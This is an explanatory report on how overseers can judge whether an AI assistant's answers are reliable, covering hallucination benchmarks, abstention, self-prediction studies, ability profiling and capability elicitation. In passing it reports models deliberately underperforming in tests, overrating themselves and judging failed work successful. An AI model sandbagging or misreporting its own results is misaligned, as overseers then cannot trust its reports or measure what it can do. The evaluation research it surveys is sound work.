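With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper prints 2, which would be correct for a target of two-thirds. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. The model that guessed 40 times now scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the cautious one still scores 60. This is Chow's rule again, and dividing every payoff in Terven and colleagues' scheme by 1 − τ gives these numbers.

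An overseer could use the same rule to check a system without asking it for a percentage. If the instructions raise the confidence target from 50% to 75% and then to 90%, a model that follows them should answer fewer questions each time and get a larger share of those right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few specialised tests for made-up answers will not help while the best-known tests still reward guessing. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper does not test it by training a model under its proposed scoring rules. Changing the penalty for wrong answers may also do less than hoped, since retraining TruthRL with different rewards barely changed how often models declined to answer.

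### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has built a test that penalises guessing, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law and health, hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. Models have no search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A second model marks each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The "hallucination rate" is then

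i / (p + i + a).

A model's hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions it did not get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong, which is 10/70, or 14%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in autumn 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon was next at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

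There is no contradiction, because accuracy depends on what a model knows and how often it tries, while the hallucination rate describes what it does when it doesn't know. An extra guess can raise accuracy but cannot lower it. The test's overall score is 100 × (c − i) divided by the number of questions, where c and i are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, so it can be used to calculate rates that were not published. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, led Artificial Analysis' accuracy ranking with 68% and had an overall score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong, or about 69% of those it did not get right. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 54, gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Leaving partly correct answers aside, an adviser who used Carbon would get fewer answers, but about 7% of them would be wrong, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1.

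A low hallucination rate does not by itself make a model's answers reliable. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort had 39% and 81%. Haiku's hallucination rate applies to the 84% of questions it did not get right, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly. Of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. An adviser deciding whether to use a given answer needs this last measure, called the selective risk.

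The overall score also allows a lot of guessing. A wrong answer loses 1 point, which by Kalai and colleagues' formula corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. A model that is 55% sure raises its expected score by answering, although nearly half of such answers will be wrong. The charity would want a much higher target for questions about evictions.

Developers can evidently reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The October revision then removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the later 59%. Developers may also have a growing incentive to discourage wild guesses, because AA-Omniscience is one of the nine tests in the firm's main ranking of models (Artificial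 Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

All these rates come from very hard questions that models had to answer from memory. An assistant with a legal database might guess less often, or it might find an irrelevant passage and answer more confidently. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for other questions.

### Questions that have no answer

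Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that someone knows. An adviser also gets questions that nobody could answer as asked. If a tenant doesn't say whether the landlord lives in the same house, for example, the adviser should ask.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Some of the questions have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack necessary information, such as a maths problem with a vital fact deleted. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones were hardly better at declining. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written prompt helped. The result suggests that training a model to reach an answer can also teach it to answer when it shouldn't, though the models date from 2025 or earlier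 and newer ones may do better.

Agreement between samples does little to reveal this problem. If the assistant assumes every time that the landlord lives elsewhere, its ten answers will match and the entropy will be zero. Stated confidence can mislead in the same way, because the answer may be correct for the situation the assistant has assumed.

### Predicting success before trying

An overseer often has to decide whether to rely on a system before it has produced anything. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on programming tasks whose results a program can check.

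In the first experiment, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were less overconfident, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

The second experiment added payoffs and feedback. Models were offered 512 sequences of nine contracts, each for one coding task. An accepted contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and a model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

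GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half, and its profits rose. It had not become better at telling good contracts from bad ones, but it had begun to act on the ability it already had. For example, a model that accepts the half it is surest of and succeeds at 60% of those earns 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 10 cents per contract. All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even though they had failed half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given those predictions, so the main problem was their overconfidence.

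A weakness of both experiments is that Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve a short task before giving its "prediction". The third experiment avoided this problem by using 499 longer software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each. Ten models estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would go on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

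Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. The models predicted, from the task description alone, their success at tasks that involved controlling a computer through typed commands. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two sets of tasks and by 15 on the harder set. Of two small models, Tmax-9B overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

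On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. Qwen3.5-9B then failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. Their forecasts may have reflected how hard the task looked, without accounting for which model would attempt it. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and GLM-5.2 predicted 96%, and both forecasts were roughly right.

Asking the model to judge its finished work did not solve the problem. Qwen3.5-9B solved that second task once in 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, judged Qwen3.5-9B's work better than Qwen3.5-9B did. When each model had to pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on the easier set, GLM-5.2 picked a successful one 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B 54% of the time.

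The charity could correct for such overconfidence by comparing past scores with the solicitor's marks, but that would not help if the assistant were just as sure of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

### Does the model know more about itself than others do?

A model can report its limits accurately without drawing on information about its own workings. For example, a model that predicts it will struggle with a tax calculation may have learned from its training data that AI systems often get such calculations wrong.

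In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict how their own behavior varies across situations. They used nine evaluations, most of which concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or cheating on a task. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and how this varies by school subject. Twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, predicted how often they would show the behavior in each situation. Blandfort and Pawar then computed the correlation r between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

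| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's forecast about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
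| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking the model about itself. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, wrongly predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections in any subject. Records of the model's own past behaviour helped, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from the same records (0.28 against 0.19). Models also described themselves too favourably. Their predictions of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

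Training models on their own records improved some narrow predictions. But it also changed the behaviour they were predicting, so a retrained model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before retraining. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by testing each model's abilities again after training.

These averages are less informative about competence than about conduct. In the one evaluation that measured capability, a model's forecast about itself, made after it had seen the questions, had a correlation of 0.43 with its results. Its forecast about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.40, and the measured results of other models had a correlation of 0.83. The subjects that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so a model's inside information about itself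 could add very little.

Their study also compared whole subjects, so it doesn't show whether a model has inside information about a single answer. The case for that is stronger, because token probabilities, repeated samples and probes all use what happened while the model was answering. The charity could reasonably use such a signal to decide which drafts to check first. But to judge whether its assistant is good at eviction law, it would probably do better to rely on other assistants' test results than on the assistant's own opinion.

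## Measuring abilities and matching them to a question's demands

In Blandfort and Pawar's study, measured results were better predictors of what a model could do than the model's own forecasts. The housing adviser might therefore look up the assistant's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. But that score is an average across the test questions, and the adviser wants to know whether the assistant can answer one particular question.

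Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. That average doesn't help predict which of two AIME problems the model will solve, even if one is very easy and the other very hard. Using an average to forecast single questions gives every question the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, like that of the constant score in the earlier table.

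The average also depends on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of about 3,800 science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the set had contained 500 copies of each of its 699 hardest questions, the score would have fallen below 40%. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist and one of Zhou's coauthors, has long argued that instead of relying on averages, evaluators should measure a system's abilities and compare them with what each question demands. If this works, an overseer can predict whether the system will answer a question correctly before asking it.

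### Item response theory

Examiners met this problem long before AI developers did, since they can't compare two pupils by their marks if one of them sat a harder paper. Item response theory, which psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century, puts the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question on a single scale. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the common two-parameter version:

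P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and a is the steepness, or how sharply the chance of success falls as questions get harder. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose the charity's assistant has an ability of 1. With a steepness of 1, it has an 88% chance of correctly answering a deposit question of difficulty −1 and a 38% chance of correctly answering an eviction question of difficulty 1.5. With a steepness of 3, the chances are 99.8% and 18%.

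The method estimates abilities, difficulties and steepnesses from a grid that records which test-takers got which questions right. It chooses the values that make that record most probable. A question that only strong test-takers answer correctly gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who answers many such questions correctly gets a high ability.

This is of little use to the adviser, because a tenant's new question was never in the grid and so has no difficulty estimate. The estimates also depend on which test-takers were in the grid. That matters more for AI systems than for schoolchildren, because a new generation of systems arrives every few months, while the population of schoolchildren changes slowly.

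### Scoring the question itself

Zhou and colleagues judge a question's difficulty from its text. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 rubrics. Each describes one kind of demand at levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. Eleven cover mental abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, and five cover areas of knowledge.

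The last two demands make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in books or online, because a system may have memorised a common one. Volume reflects how long the work takes. Ten simple sums are easier to get wrong than one, though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, which is not a demand, measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

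One of their examples is a classic psychology test. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. This question might score 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o apply all 18 rubrics to each, which gave 289,944 scores. To check the scores, five people rated a sample separately and then agreed on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and the five people's agreement with one another before the consensus averaged 0.83. This shows that people and the model apply the rubrics similarly, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true level to check either set of ratings against.

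The scores showed what existing benchmarks test. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also placed considerable demands on almost every other ability, so a wrong answer may have nothing to do with logic. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

What a level means in human terms is less clear. The original rule of thumb was that each step up makes a question ten times rarer as an achievement, so that between 1% and 10% of the world's population could answer a question at level 1 and between 0.1% and 1% could answer one at level 2. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to replace this with measured values. They define the level as

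L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of people who would answer correctly and B is a base that can differ between scales. If 1% of people could answer a question, its level would be 2 with a base of 10 and 3.3 with a base of 4. An uncalibrated 3 in logic may therefore be a much rarer achievement than a 3 in knowledge, or a much commoner one.

Romero and colleagues set the bases from the results of school tests such as PISA and from several other sources. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they had a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. They tested this approach by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best versions had low errors. The final step to the world population still depends on the model's estimates. An overseer can ignore this problem when comparing a demand with an ability on the same scale, but not when comparing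 abilities on different scales, such as a system's logic and its knowledge.

### From test results to an ability profile

To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues run it on all the questions, then take one scale at a time. At each level of that scale, they keep only the questions whose other demands are no higher. When measuring natural science, for example, they would leave out a question that scores 3 on that scale and 5 on logic, because the logic would probably explain a failure. They plot the share of right answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

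For Llama 3.1 405B on natural science, that level is 4.3. Adding copies of the hardest questions would not change it, because the success rate at level 5 would stay the same. Testing other models would not change it either, because the curve uses only this model's results.

An ability of 4.3 means that a model gets only about half of the questions at level 4.3 right, not that it has mastered everything up to level 4. Under the item response theory formula, its chance of success reaches 95% only when the demand is at least ln(19)/a, or about 2.94/a, below its ability, where a is the steepness of the curve relating success to demand. This model would be 95% reliable only up to level 1.4 if the steepness were 1, and up to level 2.8 if it were 2. An overseer who tolerates few errors therefore needs the whole curve, not just the ability score.

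Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, and picking out relevant information. So a small assistant that reasons well may still know little about housing law.

### Matching abilities to demands

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a system whose four abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question whose demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the question demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2. With a steepness of 1, the chance of success on that demand alone would be 12%. The comparison also shows why the system would fail, which a confidence score alone does not, and it suggests remedies, such as using a system with more of that ability or asking a simpler question.

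But the prediction assumes that a surplus in one ability can't make up for a shortage in another. If it could, success would be the better prediction, because the system has more than enough of the other three abilities, and its abilities add up to 9 against total demands of 5.

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every score rests on some such theory of capability, though evaluators seldom state it. Reporting an average assumes that all questions are equally informative. Item response theory drops that assumption, so it can assign different abilities to two systems with the same average. Suppose two questions have a difficulty of 0, but one has a steepness of 2 and the other 0.5. A system that gets only the steeper question right has an estimated ability of about 0.86, and one that gets only the other right has about −0.86, though both scored 50%.

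A third theory treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires addition and subtraction. Suppose pupils with the necessary skills answer wrongly 10% of the time, and pupils without them guess correctly 20% of the time. A pupil who can only add then has a 20% chance of answering correctly if the sum requires both skills, and a 90% chance if either would be enough.

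Jo and Wilson do not consider any of these theories strictly better than the others, and they ask evaluators to state and justify the one they use. For legal advice, it seems safer to assume that every ability must suffice, because a fluent letter won't make up for the wrong notice period.

They also object that all these theories treat errors as random, whereas AI systems make systematic ones. Changing the wording or format can shift a system's results in one direction. ADeLe has this problem too, because two versions of a question could have identical demands and still get different answers.

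### How well demands predict success

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues learn from data how the demands combine. For each model, they train a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are pooled, on the model's past successes and failures. The forest uses a question's 19 numbers to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It does not use the ability profile.

They compared it with two methods that use the question's text. One is a random forest that takes an embedding, a numerical summary of the words. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained further to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC for the 15 models, with the expected calibration error in brackets. More accurate models count for more in the average.

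| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank questions no better than the trained Llama does, but they give much better calibrated probabilities. Once the questions have scores, training takes four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for Llama. The demand levels' advantage in ranking appears when the questions come from a new source. On those questions the embeddings do slightly worse than chance, presumably because the forest has learned links between words and success that hold only in the old benchmarks.

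The results for new benchmarks are the most relevant to the charity because none of the 20 benchmarks consists of tenants' questions. With an AUROC of 0.747, the predictor would rank a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four.

For reasoning models, demand levels have a smaller advantage over the trained Llama. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.826 with demand levels and 0.740 with the trained Llama. For o1, it was 0.710 and 0.704. Across the six reasoning models, the advantage ranged from 0.006 to 0.044. The leading models are now all reasoning models, so these smaller margins are probably the better guide to how the method would perform today. Its probabilities remained much better calibrated than the Llama's.

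Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. A predictor learns from failures, but o1 got 84% of the questions right, and newer models would presumably get even fewer wrong. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in *ADeLe*, its account of that version, that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure appears to be the AUROC, which the 2025 paper gives as 0.882 and 0.870 for these two models on familiar tasks. An adviser would trust the predictor too much if they thought the figure meant that 88 of every 100 predictions are right, or expected it to apply to housing questions.

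Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have extended the approach from abilities to tendencies, where too much can be as harmful as too little. In one of their examples, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless system may pick the third and an overcautious one the first. They therefore multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one, so that the chance of success is high only when the tendency lies within a certain range.

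One of the four tendencies measured was answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. Tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with abilities gave better predictions than either alone. This fits the large differences in how often leading models guess, which a profile of their knowledge and reasoning would miss.

### One subject, very different tasks

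Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found that a system's performance on a few tasks in a subject can be a very poor guide to its performance on the rest. They used 31 tables of data on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. A model read one row as text, with an entry missing, and estimated the probability that the entry had a particular value. Hiding a different column created a different task, for a total of 316.

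GPT-4o mini, one of four models in the study, often had an AUROC above 0.9 on one column of a table and below 0.5 on another. Of the variation in its results, 81% was between tasks on the same table and only 19% was between tables, so success on one task did little to predict success on another.

Some columns are hard for any method to predict. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUROC by that of a standard statistical method trained on the right answers. Suppose the model scores 0.60 on one column and 0.90 on another, and the trained method scores 0.63 and 0.95. The model then reaches about 95% of the trained method's score on both columns. By this measure, 53% of the variation came from differences between tables.

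Models therefore seem to have something like expertise in a subject, but the difficulty of individual tasks largely hides it. An adviser gains little from knowing that the assistant did as well as anyone could on a question it got wrong. In Ren and colleagues' tasks, unlike legal questions, two people with identical entries can also have different outcomes, so the 19% may not apply to housing law. Still, their results support Zhou and colleagues' case against averages, and are a reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a knowledge scale can be trusted across the whole subject.

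Tests that share a label can differ just as much. According to Microsoft, benchmarks described as tests of reasoning range from basic problem-solving to tasks that also require abstraction and specialised knowledge, and the same model can score above 90% on the less demanding ones and below 15% on the more demanding ones. A model that scored 90% on one such test and 15% on another of the same length would average 52.5%, which would be a very poor estimate of its performance on either.

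### What the adviser would need

The adviser would first need a profile of the assistant as the charity runs it. The published profiles cover older models. Because test conditions can change the scores, somebody, probably the supplier or an independent tester, would have to run the assistant on thousands of questions with its own prompt and legal database. They would have to repeat this after each major update.

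The profile might still be too coarse. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* includes 362 test questions from a benchmark's law section. But law shares one knowledge scale with medicine, education, business, agriculture and engineering, so an assistant could score high on that scale while knowing almost nothing about tenancies.

The adviser would also have to trust the AI that scores each tenant's question. Because the rubrics are in plain language, the adviser can understand why the scorer gives a question a high level for logical reasoning when it involves two notices with conflicting dates. But judging how much specialist law a question requires takes some knowledge of the law, which the adviser lacks.

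The charity could avoid much of this by using its own file. A language model would score the 1,000 past questions on the 18 scales, and a simple predictor would learn from the solicitor's marks which demands go with wrong answers. The charity could set aside 200 of the questions and check whether the assistant correctly answered about 90% of those with a predicted 90% chance of success. The adviser would then need to believe only that the levels had predicted the assistant's errors, not that a level of 4 means anything in itself. Because the whole file contains just 200 errors, the predictor should use few scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six gave results close to those of the full set.

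This check could still miss questions that are harder than they look. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice she is due and does not mention that she shares a kitchen with her landlord. If the assistant gets the question wrong because it takes her for an ordinary tenant, the scorer may make the same mistake and rate the question as routine. If such cases are rare in the file, the predictor will give the answer a high chance of being right.

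## Drawing out a system's best performance: capability elicitation

An ability profile, like any test result, can mislead if the test gave the system no fair chance to succeed. Suppose a consultant tests the charity's assistant on eviction questions without noticing that its legal database is switched off, and the assistant gets nearly all of them wrong. An adviser would be mistaken to treat this result as the limit of what the assistant can do.

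In a similar case in 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of the low score to the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest part.

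OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. It matters because a model that fails to solve a hard problem might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool, whereas a model that solves it, other than by luck or from memory, has shown that it can. Evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute therefore treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR found better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model on some tasks requiring many independent steps. A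 model might also underperform on purpose in tests, which is another reason not to treat a low score as the limit of its ability.

### Two scores for one model

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, confirmed the result. But Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

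ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, under which the previous model scored 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The adapted one, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI had done in July. The model presumably scored lower on the standard harness because it lost its earlier reasoning and had only its notes to work from.

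Astra's 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 is based on how many actions it took compared with the number people needed, not on the share of games it won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The provider adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but it has a fair point that the adapted setup is closer to how people use its products.

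Comparing a score obtained with an adapter to one obtained without can be very misleading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% without one, which makes Argon look stronger. But Faisal reports that Argon scored only 49.8% on the standard harness. Mixing the two kinds of score can just as easily exaggerate progress over time. The standard score rose remarkably, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, but using Astra's adapter score of 99.9% would overstate the gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for using the higher score to declare that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

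Users may also find a model undependable even if it has a perfect score. According to TecStudio, users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it stopped in the middle of long tasks to ask strange questions, gave answers that were hard to interpret and repeated steps in loops. It scored the same as its predecessor on an index of programming ability. The complaints are anecdotal, but they concern ordinary use, which is what an adviser would experience.

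### The steps of elicitation

Evaluators usually start by making the prompt clearer, since this is the easiest change and a model may fail because it misunderstands what the test requires. ARC Prize found and corrected such a problem in its own prompt, as its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* describes. The new prompt explicitly invites the model to carry information forward and explains that the harness will carry out the last action the model mentions. Without that explanation, a model that discussed several moves could lose a turn by naming the wrong one last.

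The next step is to include examples. The charity could show its assistant three letters that the solicitor has approved, which would convey the right length, tone and level of detail better than a page of instructions. Examples help most when the model has the relevant knowledge but the prompt leaves the form of the answer unclear. They will not supply the law on houseboats unless one of them contains it.

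Tools and scaffolding can also improve a model's performance considerably. Tools let a model take actions such as searching a database or running a program, and scaffolding is the software that organises its work, for example by storing notes or checking a draft. In the tests on New South Wales tenancy law described earlier, adding them cut serious errors by almost three-quarters without any change of model.

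ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added programs to handle combat, deal with the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

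A fourth step is to allow more computation. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, raising effort from low to medium added 21 points, but raising it from extra high to maximum added only 3. Gains from longer reasoning typically level off, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. A little reasoning did worse than none, so more effort does not always help. With the adapter, effort hardly affected the score, so the benefit of one elicitation step can depend on whether evaluators have taken another.

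Extra computation also cannot supply a missing fact, such as whether a tenant shares a home with her landlord. If two tenants send the same message but need different answers, the assistant will on average answer at most one of them correctly, however long it reasons. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves a general version of this. The paper also distinguishes steps that make better use of the information a system has from steps that give it new information or new powers. Asking the tenant about her living arrangements is the second kind of step.

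Evaluators can also have a system attempt a task several times, but they then need a way to pick out a good attempt. In the programming tests described earlier, even GLM-5.2 often picked a failed attempt. Selection is easier when a program can check the result, as it can for a word limit but not for whether a letter gets the law right. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with requirements that a program could check. Generating several responses and rejecting the bad ones made Qwen3-4B, a small model, more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in the study.

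The last and most expensive step is further training. A little may bring out knowledge that a model already has but fails to use, while a lot may teach it something new, in which case the test result no longer describes the original model. The improvement in a model's answers can be modest, as it was with TruthRL training.

The best results usually come from combining several steps. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system built on an open model and run without internet access. For ARC-AGI-3, its agents tested guesses about each game's rules in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. One entry switched to further-trained versions of the model after six hours. The system's best score on the public leaderboard was 75.56%, achieved in nine hours on a single graphics card.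 Frieder attributes such results to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

### The best of five attempts, or all five

An adviser needs to know what the assistant will do today, and its best performance may be a poor guide to that. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of getting a letter right each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. (This 70% is a success rate, unlike Astra's score on the standard harness.) The chance that at least one of five attempts is right is

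1 − 0.3⁵ = 1 − 0.00243 ≈ 99.8%.

The chance that all five are right is

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A company could truthfully advertise 99.8%, but an adviser who asks once and uses the answer will get a bad letter three times in ten. An adviser who handles five such cases in a day has a 17% chance of sending out five good letters.

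Asking five times and following the majority would help somewhat, if the letters reach conclusions the adviser can compare. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of being right, at least three of five would be right 84% of the time. But attempts at the same question are rarely independent. The table shows three ways an assistant could average a 70% success rate.

| Chance of success at each attempt | At least one of five right | At least three right | All five right |
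|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| 100% on half the questions, 0% on a fifth, two-thirds on the rest | 80% | 74% | 54% |
| 100% on 70% of questions, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Repeating the question does not help in the last case. The charity could find out which row its assistant resembles by running 50 questions from the file five times each and having the solicitor mark all the answers.

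Tenants often put the same question in different words, and running the same prompt again still doesn't capture that variation. Dong and colleagues measured it with 541 instructions from an existing test, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. They made ten versions of each instruction by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a detail such as the word count. Their measure, reliable@10, counts an instruction as a success only if the model meets the requirements in all ten versions.

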